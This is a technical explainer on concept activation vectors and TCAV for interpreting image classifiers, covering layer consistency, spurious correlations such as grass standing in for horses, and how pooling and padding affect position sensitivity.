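This is a strict requirement. Most convolutional networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose f is a single ReLU and u is 2. If a is 3, adding u raises the output from 3 to 5, so v has to be 2. If a is −1, the output rises from 0 to 1, so v has to be 1. If a is −5, the output stays at 0, so v has to be 0. No single v works for all three inputs.

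Nicolson and colleagues work out when consistency is possible, assuming that f is smooth. Since v is the same for every input, the slope of f at a + u has to equal its slope at a. The slope therefore repeats each time we add u, which means that f must have the form

f(a) = Ma + b + g(a)

where M is a non-zero matrix, b is a constant and g is a function that repeats with period u. If f is purely linear, g is constant and v is just Mu. Otherwise, the network would need a repeating pattern whose period happened to match the CAV, which Nicolson and colleagues consider unlikely.

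However, vectors that are inconsistent across layers don't necessarily harm a ranking. ReLU can make two values equal but never reverses their order, so two layers can give similar rankings even when no pair of vectors has exactly the same effect in both.

### How far apart the layers are in practice

Nicolson and colleagues measured the gap between the two sides of the equation, which they call the consistency error, for "striped" vectors in ResNet-50. To keep the results realistic, they scaled each step to about 1% of the average length of the layer's activations. They compared the later layer's ordinary CAV with random vectors and with a vector adjusted by gradient descent to minimize the error.

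The ordinary CAVs had a lower error than random vectors, so the two layers' directions were related. The adjusted vector's error was lower still, but not zero. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the layers represent different components of the same concept. Images generated to match the "car" vectors support this, since those for earlier layers contained box-like shapes, while those for later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. Walker found that in a vision transformer, the error peaked in the middle layers and was usually lower for boundary vectors than for CAVs.

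These differences can change the conclusion of a TCAV test. In Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The linear classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer tested, so low accuracy doesn't explain the contradiction. In ResNet-50, "striped" classifiers were over 96% accurate in all the layers tested. Stripes appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely when tested in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity. In a network that detects melanoma, a ruler in the photograph appeared to raise the melanoma score when tested in one layer and lower it when tested in another, although the classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

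To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues gave each pair of concept and class a layer consistency score:

|2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above that of random vectors − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side, 0.5 if six out of eight are, and 0 if they are evenly split.

| | Elements | ImageNet photographs (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
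| Complete disagreement (score of 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

Complete disagreement was therefore rare. If eight layers each had an independent 50% chance of scoring above the random level, the mean would be about 0.27, and the layers would split evenly 27% of the time. But the measure is lenient, because it counts a score barely above the random level as agreeing with a score of 1. The ImageNet figures also come from only 96 concept-class pairs, tested in eight late layers.

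### Merging the vectors

GCAV, a method by He and colleagues, is meant to remove these disagreements by building one vector from all the layers. For each layer, a small network compresses the CAV to a common length, usually 4,096 numbers. Another network then learns to bring the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together and keep them apart from vectors learned from random images. A third network combines them into a single global vector. The method then expands this back into one vector per layer, which researchers can use for ordinary TCAV tests and concept maps.

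The merged vectors gave TCAV scores that varied much less across layers. The table shows the mean score across layers for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation in brackets. He et al. consider "zigzagged" irrelevant to this class.

| Network | Striped, separate CAVs | Striped, merged | Zigzagged, separate CAVs | Zigzagged, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 (0.185) | 0.70 (0.042) | 0.65 (0.232) | 0.50 (0.027) |
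| ResNet50V2 | 0.59 (0.073) | 0.60 (0.050) | 0.58 (0.051) | 0.60 (0.049) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.60 (0.145) | 0.60 (0.017) | 0.62 (0.095) | 0.63 (0.031) |

This steadiness is expected because the training directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores. That penalty has three times the weight of the term that keeps the merged vectors close to the originals. A vector that scored 0.5 in every layer would incur no such penalty, but it would be uninformative. In GoogLeNet, merging widened the gap between "striped" and "zigzagged", which suggests a real improvement. In the other two networks, "zigzagged" still scored at least as high as "striped", though the scores were more consistent across layers.

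The tighter concept maps are also ambiguous. Much of an ordinary CAV in a late layer depends on chance, so combining several could remove noise and improve the estimate of the concept's direction. But averaging many CAVs from the same layer might do this too, and He and colleagues compared their maps only with those from ordinary CAVs. A map that concentrates on the zebra's body also looks right whether the vector represents stripes or zebras.

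They also altered the "dotted" example images to make dots look important to the class "zebra". The TCAV score in the targeted layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with ordinary CAVs, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with merged ones. The merged vectors are therefore harder to manipulate through one layer, but they may not follow the concept more closely. If Nicolson and colleagues are right that layers represent different components of a concept, merging may also hide differences that a researcher would want to see.

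### Choosing a layer for a ranking

Ranking images by concept requires a layer where the vector can detect the concept in new images. Bai and colleagues recommend the latest layer that still predicts the concept well, because earlier layers contain more information irrelevant to the network's task. They find it by retraining the last layer, then the last two, and so on, until accuracy stops improving. For a linear CAV, a simpler method is to train a vector in each of several layers and compare their accuracy on images held back from training. Nicolson and colleagues focused on vectors with at least 90% accuracy.

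Later layers are often the best choice, but not always. In Elements, colours were easy to recognise in every layer, while shapes and textures were harder in an early one. In the melanoma network, accuracy for dark corners and dark borders fell in later layers. Nicolson and colleagues avoided the last convolutional layer for TCAV in their main experiments, because the gradient there is the same for every image, so each vector's score can only be 0 or 1. That layer could still work for ranking, which doesn't use gradients.

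A concept vector can be accurate overall even if it misses a whole cluster of examples. If 90% of the striped examples are zebras and 10% are tigers, a vector can miss every tiger and still find 90% of the striped images. We can check for this by looking at where each kind of example falls in the ranking. If one kind ends up near the bottom, we can train a vector for each kind and rank every image by its highest score. We can also compare the rankings from two or three layers where the vectors are accurate. Images whose rank changes a lot between layers may show only some of the concept's components.

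## Does the vector capture the concept or what appears alongside it?

Horses in photographs are usually standing in a pasture, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out, so a probe for "horse" can succeed by detecting grass. Suppose 90% of the concept set and 20% of the negative set show grass. A probe that responds only to grass then labels 90% of the horse pictures and 80% of the others correctly, for an average accuracy of 85%. Testing on held-out images won't reveal the problem if they come from the same source, because most of those horses are on grass too.

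A trained probe will usually rely on both cues, since both help to separate the images. In a layer with one channel for horses and one for grass, the vector for "horse" might be (0.6, 0.8). Such a vector would violate the second claim in the matching assumption, that the vector follows the concept and not something that accompanies it, even though the layer has a direction for horses alone, (1, 0).

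*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and less well beyond that. If each concept appears in half of the images, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of images have both concepts or neither. In the example, the correlation between horses and grass is 0.70.

### A probe trained on another probe's mistakes

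Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can do without ever seeing its concept. They took 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from a collection of annotated images, and recorded ResNet50's activations in a late layer. For each object, they then did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary probe, using logistic regression, on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
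2. They ran this probe on more images without the object until they had 50 that it wrongly labelled as containing it.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the 50 negative images in step 1.
4. They tested both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The ordinary probes were 81% accurate on average, and the second probes were 74% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so the second probes kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing, despite having no examples of the object. Their false positives suggest that they relied on related content. Images wrongly labeled "car" showed roads and buildings, those labeled "building" showed sky, and those labeled "dog" showed other animals.

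The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. At this angle, about 38% (0.62²) of the ordinary vector's squared length lies along the direction learned without the object. By comparison, the most similar vectors for two different objects, "countertop" and "toilet", had a cosine similarity of 0.54, and those for "sink" and "toilet" had 0.44.

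If v is the ordinary vector and f is the one learned from false positives, this formula removes the shared piece:

v_cured = v − (f · v) f

In the horse example, v is (0.6, 0.8). If all the false positives are empty pastures, f is (0, 1) and f · v is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8f from v leaves (0.6, 0). Scaled to length one, this is (1, 0), the direction for horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated artificial images to match the "car" vector before and after the removal, and the roads and plants were far less prominent in the images for the second vector.

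The formula can also remove too much. If some of the false positives are cows, which partly activate the horse channel, f might be (0.28, 0.96). The result, scaled to length one, is then (0.96, −0.28), so grass lowers an image's horse score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that using the formula assumes it works better than adding the false positives to the negative set and retraining.

The experiment's design accounts for part of the 0.62. The false positives were selected using the first probe, so they are bound to lie in the direction of its vector, even if some of that direction is noise. The two probes also share their negative images, which alone can produce a high cosine. For example, if three sets of images differ only by chance and the vectors are differences of means, the two vectors are A − N and B − N, where A and B are the chance deviations of the two positive averages and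 N is that of the shared negative average. In a space with many dimensions, these deviations are nearly at right angles and about equally long. If their length is 1, the dot product of the two vectors is about N · N = 1 and each vector has length about √2, so their cosine is about 0.5. Logistic regression may behave somewhat differently, but the comparison with "sink" and "toilet" is only fair if those vectors shared their negatives too.

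The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence, because chance features of the shared negatives don't help with new images. It shows that a probe can do well without learning the object. It doesn't prove that the ordinary probes reached 81% in the same way, although their accuracy fell almost to chance when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images. Not everything the second probes learned is spurious, since fur and eyes are part of being a dog even if they don't distinguish dogs from cats.

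### Red triangles

It is hard to know which associations a network has learned from photographs, so Nicolson and colleagues created the Elements dataset to control them. Each image contains four objects, and a program chooses each object's colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Its classes are combinations of these, such as "striped triangles", so an accurate network has to combine the concepts correctly.

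They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue.
- In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles.

They define a vector for one concept as entangled with a second concept if every image that shows the second has a higher dot product with the vector than every image that doesn't. Few real vectors would meet this condition, so they compared the vectors by cosine similarity instead. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as two vectors for the same concept.

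Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities. An object can't be both red and blue, so the "red" vector also encoded "not blue" and "not green". A vector can therefore encode more than the concept it is named after, even when the dataset is perfectly balanced.

Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had high scores, although colour isn't part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images containing striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the network probably didn't use red, and that the high score was a side effect of the entangled vectors.

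Nothing in the errors suggests that the network used red, but they don't rule it out. In the second version, every red striped object is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would never make a mistake because of it. Red striped squares, which this version excludes, would be a clearer test.

### When opposites look alike

Nicolson and colleagues then examined a more realistic case, a ResNet50 network they had retrained to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. They learned vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and blood vessels, which experts had labelled as regular, irregular or absent. They also labelled three possible confounders themselves. Rulers, dark corners and dark borders have nothing to do with the disease, but a network might still rely on them.

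With random images as negatives, the probes for medical features were 50–65% accurate, so some were no better than guessing. With images labelled "absent" as negatives, accuracy rose to 60–75%. The probes for confounders, such as rulers, reached 80–90%, which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of these concepts. If a set of medical examples contained more rulers than its negative set, a probe could learn to detect rulers instead of the medical feature, because rulers are easier to detect.

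The "absent" negatives improved accuracy but also changed what the vectors meant. Regular and irregular blood vessels are opposites, so we would expect their vectors to be less similar to each other than to the vectors for other features. Instead, the vector for regular vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. Several other pairs of opposites were also each other's closest match. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused it.

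A two-channel example shows how this can happen. Channel 1 responds to visible vessels and channel 2 to their irregularity. The average activations are (0, 0) when vessels are absent, (2, −1) when they are regular and (2, 1) when they are irregular. Subtracting the "absent" average gives the vectors (2, −1) and (2, 1), whose cosine is 0.6 because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. With the same concept images but random negatives that average (1, 0), the vectors become (1, −1) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0. Using irregular vessels as the negatives for the same images of regular vessels gives (0, −2), which represents regularity alone.

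The problem was hard to see from the TCAV scores. They were high for irregular features in the melanoma class, as a doctor would expect, and many were consistent across layers with either set of negatives. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores, because the probes trained with random negatives were too inaccurate and the vectors trained with "absent" negatives didn't seem to represent their concepts.

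### One concept, two photo collections

The choice of concept images matters at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned vectors for the same concepts from two widely used photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors came from the same network, a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For 32 concepts, they measured how often each vector ranked a new image with the concept above one without it, using images from the vector's own collection.

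| Concept | Cosine between the two vectors | Pairs in the right order, Pascal | Pairs in the right order, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.02 | 83% | 93% |
| Bag | 0.01 | 75% | 79% |
| Pole | 0.06 | 79% | 89% |
| Box | 0.09 | 80% | 83% |
| Ceiling | 0.27 | 93% | 97% |
| Average of all 32 | 0.09 | 88% | 92% |

Both vectors for "rock" separated the images well, yet they were at right angles to each other, so each must have captured almost entirely different features of the rocks in its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Some of the difference may also be training noise, since even vectors learned from the same concept images can vary a lot.

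They recommend choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data, and conclude that the explanations apply only to images like those used to learn the vector. A "rock" vector learned from one collection may therefore not rank another collection well, even if it did very well on held-back images from the first.

### Separating concepts that occur together

One response is to learn several vectors at once and push them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. They started with differences of means, then adjusted all the vectors to minimise

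(error in fitting the activations) + α × (penalty for vectors that aren't at right angles)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were at or close to right angles, and on average they separated images with and without each attribute almost as well as before. The effect varied by attribute, with "pale skin" improving the most and "young" losing the most. With a very large α, the penalty takes over and the vectors no longer represent their concepts.

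To see what the vectors captured, Erogullari and colleagues moved the activations of an image-generating network along the "necktie" vector. Moving along the original vector added a necktie, but also a moustache and glasses. Moving along the adjusted vector added the necktie and changed the face much less.

However, the vectors for two different concepts shouldn't always be at right angles. Beards and moustaches are both facial hair, so their vectors arguably ought to overlap. A low cosine between two vectors also doesn't prove that each captures only its own concept because, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note, most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway.

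Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the predicted class. Their method, ICON, finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly, removes both from the data, and repeats. Within each combination, it takes the concepts in order of weight and assigns each only the variation that the earlier ones didn't explain.

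Suppose a brain-scan network's activations vary with patients' sex and income, which are correlated. Sex alone explains 50% of the variation, income alone explains 30%, and both together explain 55%. If sex has the larger weight, it is credited first and gets 50%, leaving 5% for income. If income were credited first, it would get 30%, leaving 25% for sex. The data can't determine which concept should get the shared 25%. Rane and colleagues give it to the stronger concept by convention, to avoid flagging concepts that are merely correlated with an important one.

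In a test on simulated images with 100 possible concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the image, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of seven other methods in each layer scored 0.52 and 0.39. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew at least eightfold, while the importance ICON assigned to them rose by at most 20%.

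Rane and colleagues also audited a skin cancer network that had never seen images with the outline of a microscope lens. As they raised the share of melanoma images in the audit with this artefact from 10% to 90%, its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always assigned the artefact less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers. The linear probe assigned it up to 12%, and scores based on CAVs stayed high. When they trained networks on images with the artefact, the importance ICON assigned to it at the output rose to 43% as it became more common in the melanoma images.

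The CAV scores could still be right here, because TCAV measures only how the output would respond to more of a concept. A network could respond to the outline of a lens without having learned it as a sign of melanoma, so a high score isn't evidence of a learned shortcut.

A test on real data supports ICON's results. Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, with 60% accuracy. A linear probe suggested that the network used sex, binge drinking itself and several health measures, whereas ICON suggested that it used mainly sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance.

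ICON can only divide the variation among the concepts we give it. In the skin cancer networks, about 80% or more of the variation in every hidden layer remained unexplained, either because concepts were missing or because the layer encoded concepts non-linearly. ICON measures importance and doesn't produce a cleaned vector for each concept, so we can use it to identify a questionable ranking or map, but not to directly replace the vector used to produce it.

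### Whose association is it?

Nicolson and colleagues see entanglement as a fault that can also be informative. Skies are often blue, so a network might reasonably represent "sky" and "blue" in similar directions. Comparing vectors can reveal which concepts the network associates, which could be valuable when an association is harmful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a well-known classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Similar vectors for "horse" and "copyright tag" would be a useful clue that it relied on the tag.

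But the similarity may come from the example images instead of the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues got very different vectors from the same network by changing the photo collection. In the skin cancer audit, the linear probe's score for the lens rose with the lens's correlation in the audit images, even though the network stayed the same.

The same doubt applies to the red triangles. Nicolson and colleagues made the concept images for "red" from red objects with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. In the second version of Elements, the only red shapes are triangles. If they drew the concept images from that version, all the images would show red triangles, and the vector would partly represent triangles even if the network kept colour and shape completely separate.

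We can test where the association comes from by learning the vector again from examples that don't pair the two concepts. For "red", we would use red squares and circles as well as red triangles, with the same mix of shapes among the negatives. If the new vector is still close to "triangle", the network probably represents the two concepts in similar directions. If the similarity disappears, it came from the original examples. When two concepts always occur together, as some medical signs do, edited images may be the only way to run this test.

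### What happens to rankings and maps

Using the "horse" vector (0.6, 0.8), three photographs might get these concept scores:

| Photograph | Activations (horse, grass) | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Horse in a pasture | (5, 8) | 0.996 |
| Empty pasture | (0, 8) | 0.80 |
| Horse on a beach | (5, 0) | 0.60 |

The ranking puts a horse first, but it places an empty pasture above a horse on a beach. It could still be useful in a riding school's archive, where almost every field contains a horse, but in a collection of landscapes it would mostly return fields. The "CEO" vector that ranked pinstripes highly is a milder case of the same problem.

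Correlated cues can also distort comparisons between groups. If a "necktie" vector partly represents moustaches, a man with a moustache and no tie may rank above a woman wearing a tie. Someone counting the women with ties among the top images would then underestimate how many women wear them.

A concept map can reveal a cue that a ranking doesn't, because the cue often appears in a different part of the image from the concept. With the same vector, a position on the horse with activations (5, 0) contributes 3, and a position on the grass with activations (0, 5) contributes 4, so the grass is brighter than the horse in the map. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a real example in their maps for "building", which often highlighted an upper corner of the image. They suspect that the vector was detecting sky as a sign of an outdoor photograph.

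Erogullari and colleagues tested this by adding two cues to photographs of people. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and to 10% of those without one. Heatmaps for the original "timestamp" vector highlighted the box as well as the timestamp. After they pushed the vectors towards right angles with each other, the heatmaps concentrated on the timestamp.

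Some entanglement shows up only as negative values, so a heatmap that hides them would miss it. Blond hair and neckties rarely appeared together in the celebrity photographs, and the original heatmaps for each had negative values where the other appeared.

A map also can't separate concepts that appear in the same place. If a "red" vector partly represents triangles, its map of a red triangle will still highlight the right object. We would have to map a blue triangle and a red square to detect the mixture. If the vector represents only red, the blue triangle should stay dark and the red square should be as bright as the red triangle.

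## Does the vector mean the same thing at every position?

A flattened vector has a separate weight for every position, so it can respond to a concept in one part of an image but not in another. Suppose a layer has one channel, which responds to stripes, and a grid of two positions, left and right. If every striped example image has its stripes on the left, the concept set might have mean activations of (4, 0) and the negative set (0, 0). The difference of means, scaled to length one, is (1, 0). An image striped on the left, with activations (4, 0), has a dot product of 4 with this vector, while an image striped just as strongly on the right, with activations (0, 4), has a dot product of 0.

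Pooling the vector replaces both weights with their average, 0.5, so both images score 0.5 × 4 = 2. Their concept maps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), each bright on the correct side. With the original vector, the second image's map would be blank.

### How position enters the score

To see how the two scores are related in general, we can write each weight as its channel's average weight plus a deviation, and each activation as its channel's average activation plus a deviation. Multiplying these and adding up over all positions gives four sums per channel. Two of them are zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. This leaves

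flattened score = Σ_c v̄_c × s_c + Σ_c Σ_p (v(c, p) − v̄_c) × (a(c, p) − ā_c)

where p is a position, v̄_c and ā_c are the average weight and average activation of channel c, and s_c is the channel's total activation. The first part is the pooled score. The second is the covariance between the weights and the activations across positions, multiplied by the number of positions. It is positive if the strongest activations are where the weights are largest, and negative if they are elsewhere.

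The table applies this to the vector (1, 0).

| Stripes | Activations | Pooled score | Covariance term | Flattened score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | (4, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| On the right | (0, 4) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| On the right, very strong | (0, 10) | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Everywhere | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A ranking and a map can therefore give conflicting results for the same image. If we rank with the flattened vector but draw maps with the pooled one, which Visual-TCAV and *ConEx* use for their maps, the third image has the brightest spot but ties for last place in the ranking. This can be hard to notice when a texture fills the image evenly, as in the last row, because the covariance term is then zero. A ranking of textile close-ups could look perfect even with a vector that gives no weight to half the image.

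### Left, right, edges and middle

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent with respect to two locations if its dot product is higher for every image with the concept in the first location than for every image with the concept in the second. The vector (1, 0) meets this condition for left and right. Such a vector can exist only if the layer's activations encode where the concept is. They usually do in a convolutional network, because the receptive fields of different positions cover different regions of the image.

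To check a vector for this, Nicolson and colleagues put its weights back into the layer's grid and calculate the Euclidean length of the weights at each position, which they call the spatial norm. For example, weights of 3 and −4 give a norm of 5. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to a dot product. They prefer the norm to the average because large positive and negative weights can average out to zero at a position that has a strong effect.

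Uneven norms are a clear sign of spatial dependence, but equal norms don't rule it out. The one-channel vector (1, −1) has a norm of 1 on both sides, yet it gives the left-striped image a score of 4 and the right-striped image −4. The average weights, which Nicolson and colleagues also plotted for some vectors, would show the difference in this case.

They tested whether the example images could make a vector spatially dependent. In their Elements dataset, they generated concept images with the concept in only some positions, such as red objects only on the left or only on the right. They couldn't move the objects in photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges. With both kinds of images, the norms were highest roughly where the concept had been and close to zero in some other areas. When the concept could appear anywhere, the norms averaged over many vectors were nearly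 uniform.

The individual vectors behind that average varied a lot. In a late layer of ResNet, Nicolson and colleagues plotted the norms of individual "striped" vectors, each trained with a different set of random photographs as negatives. Each vector had its own pattern of strong and weak areas, and the patterns evened out only when the researchers averaged across vectors. A TCAV test uses many vectors, so some of this variation averages out. But a ranking made with a single vector depends partly on whether the stripes fall in that vector's strong areas. Averaging the vectors before ranking should reduce this problem, and pooling removes the position-specific weights.

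### Striped triangles on the left

Spatially dependent vectors can also show whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, TCAV scores were high for "striped" and "triangle", and for the vectors learned from striped objects and triangles on the left. Scores for the vectors learned from objects on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors.

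An accurate network has to distinguish left from right to recognise this class, so the experiment checks the method against a known answer. Nicolson and colleagues also give examples from ordinary photographs, including the class "anemone fish", where the edge and middle versions of at least one concept had scores on opposite sides of the random level. Because they selected these examples, the results show that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

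The test also depends on the layers after the vector's layer. Like the flattened score, a sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so we can split it into the same two parts, with the gradient in place of the activations. If the layer feeds directly into average pooling and a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every position. The covariance term is then zero, and the position of the vector's weights in the grid makes no difference. TCAV can detect a difference between left and right only if later layers treat the two sides differently.

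### Making a vector indifferent to position

Suppose we want a pattern to get the same score wherever it appears in the activation maps. If channel c has an activation of 1 at position p and everything else is zero, the score is v(c, p). If the activation moves to position q, the score becomes v(c, q). For these to be equal for every pair of positions, all of the channel's weights must be the same number, α_c:

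v(c, h, w) = α_c

This is the condition under which, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show, flattening and pooling give the same score:

v · a = Σ_c Σ_h Σ_w α_c × a(c, h, w) = Σ_c α_c × s_c

A probe trained on the channel totals s_c therefore satisfies the constraint automatically. Averages give the same direction as totals, since averaging divides every total by the same constant.

Pooling adds up the activations across positions, so shuffling the positions in the activation grid wouldn't change a pooled vector's score. The score therefore depends on how a pattern's parts are arranged only where individual activations already reflect that arrangement.

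Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that flattened vectors are inefficient, because a probe with separate weights for each position needs examples of the concept in many places. They also expect the extra weights to make it easier for a probe to pick up spurious cues.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measured how pooling affects stability. For each concept, they trained 15 pooled and 15 flattened vectors, each on 80 example images, with different starting conditions. In ResNet50, the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept was 0.87 to 0.97 for pooled vectors, depending on the layer, and 0.62 to 0.75 for flattened ones. However, the flattened vectors separated the concepts slightly better in this network.

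Mikriukov and colleagues also tried the reverse of pooling, averaging over the channels to get one weight per position. These vectors were often consistent but much worse at separating concepts, so in these tests the channels carried most of the information about a concept. The concepts were textures such as stripes and, in other networks, body parts pasted onto artificial backgrounds. None had a natural place in the image, which favours pooling. They suggest that position could be more useful for concepts such as "sky" and "ground", but they didn't test these.

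### The bright corner in the "building" maps

Pooling doesn't always remove the influence of position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a bright upper corner in their maps for "building", which is easy to explain if the vector is flattened. Sky is usually at the top, so a probe can detect outdoor photographs by giving weight to only a few positions there.

Pooled vectors were much less likely to highlight the corner, and their maps fitted the buildings better. But the corner highlighting didn't disappear completely, which surprised Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who would expect a sky detector to highlight the whole sky. They compared the maps by eye and don't report how much the effect shrank.

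A pooled vector has the same weights everywhere, so the weights can't explain why the corner stands out. The activations there must differ from those in the rest of the sky, even if the sky looks the same throughout. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from padding, the border of extra values (usually zeros) that many convolutional networks add around a grid so that filtering doesn't shrink it.

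A row of four pixels shows how padding can reveal position. Take a filter three pixels wide with weights (0, 0, 1), which copies the value on its right:

- (9, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, 9) becomes (0, 0, 9, 0)

The filter could copy the 9 in the first row only if it were centred one step outside the image, which never happens. The two outputs sum to 0 and 9, so the difference remains after pooling. The filter and the pattern are the same in both rows, but the response depends on the pattern's position.

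Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks can learn to exploit this. A network with a single 5 × 5 filter followed by pooling perfectly distinguished images with a patch in the top left from images with an identical patch in the bottom right. They then placed small photographs on a black background and added increasingly wide borders to test how far from the edge a network could still distinguish the two locations. ResNet-18 could do so 128 pixels from the edge. Every pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge, so the effect can reach the whole image.

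Padding may also explain why one corner would stand out. Some ResNet layers move their filters two positions at a time to shrink the grid. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that with a 224 × 224 image, these filters reach the padding only on the top and left. For example, a row of four values with a zero at each end has six cells. A filter three cells wide covers cells 1–3 and then 3–5, so it uses the left zero but never reaches the right one. This imbalance gave some trained filters lopsided weights, and retraining the networks on 225 × 225 images greatly reduced the problem.

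In the example that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe in most detail, the bright corner is the upper left, which fits this account, but they didn't test the account. A direct test would be to learn "building" vectors from a network trained on 225 × 225 images and see whether the corner fades.

Padding can affect scores enough to matter in practice. Alsallakh and colleagues examined a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when the light was in a certain band near the top of the image. Moving the scene up or down raised the score well above the detection threshold. When they replaced the zero padding with mirrored values from the edge, the scores became nearly constant across the image.

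### Position that survives pooling

If some channels respond more strongly on the left and others on the right, their totals reveal where an object is. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested how much position information pooled activations can hold. They placed small photographs in one cell of a black grid and trained a network to name the cell using only one pooled number per channel, which it did with 100% accuracy even on a 7 × 7 grid. When they shuffled the order of the channels, accuracy on that grid fell to 21%, which shows that position was encoded in which channels were active. The unshuffled network was also 100% accurate with two alternatives to zero padding, so encoding position doesn't require zeros.

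This network was trained to report location, but Islam and colleagues also recovered location from a ResNet-18 trained only to classify photographs. They kept the network fixed and trained one weight per channel for each location, which amounts to learning a pooled vector for "top left", another for "top centre", and so on. If most of the buildings in a concept set are on the same side of the image, a pooled vector for "building" could also encode location.

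Networks can also depend on these channels. Islam and colleagues studied a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and ranked its channels by how much their pooled activations changed when they flipped the image. Removing the top 500 of 2,048 channels reduced the average overlap with the correct labels from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels reduced it only to 70.5%.

Vision transformers get position more directly, because they divide an image into patches and are usually given each patch's location. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found that linear probes could identify which of 196 locations a patch came from, with up to 100% accuracy in the early layers. Removing about 20 positional features reduced accuracy to between 4% and 28% immediately afterwards. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) found that some transformers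 trained without labels have output channels whose values rise steadily across the image, almost regardless of its content. Transformers trained with supervision had much less of this bias.

A channel like this is less of a problem for a concept vector than it sounds. If its activations are the same for every image, its mean is the same in the concept and negative sets, so the difference of means gives it a weight of zero. If another method gave the channel some weight, it would add the same amount to every image's dot product. That wouldn't change the ranking, but it would make one side of every concept map brighter.

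### The "dog" test before and after pooling

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used pooled vectors to repeat their "dog" test, in which dog breeds had higher TCAV scores than most of ResNet50's other classes. With flattened vectors, the methods' scores often differed by a small, fairly constant amount across the 1,000 classes, and some related classes, such as primates, also had raised scores. With pooled vectors, the methods' scores were very similar and closer to 0.5 overall. The peak for primates was also smaller, especially for ordinary classifier vectors and those trained on outlines.

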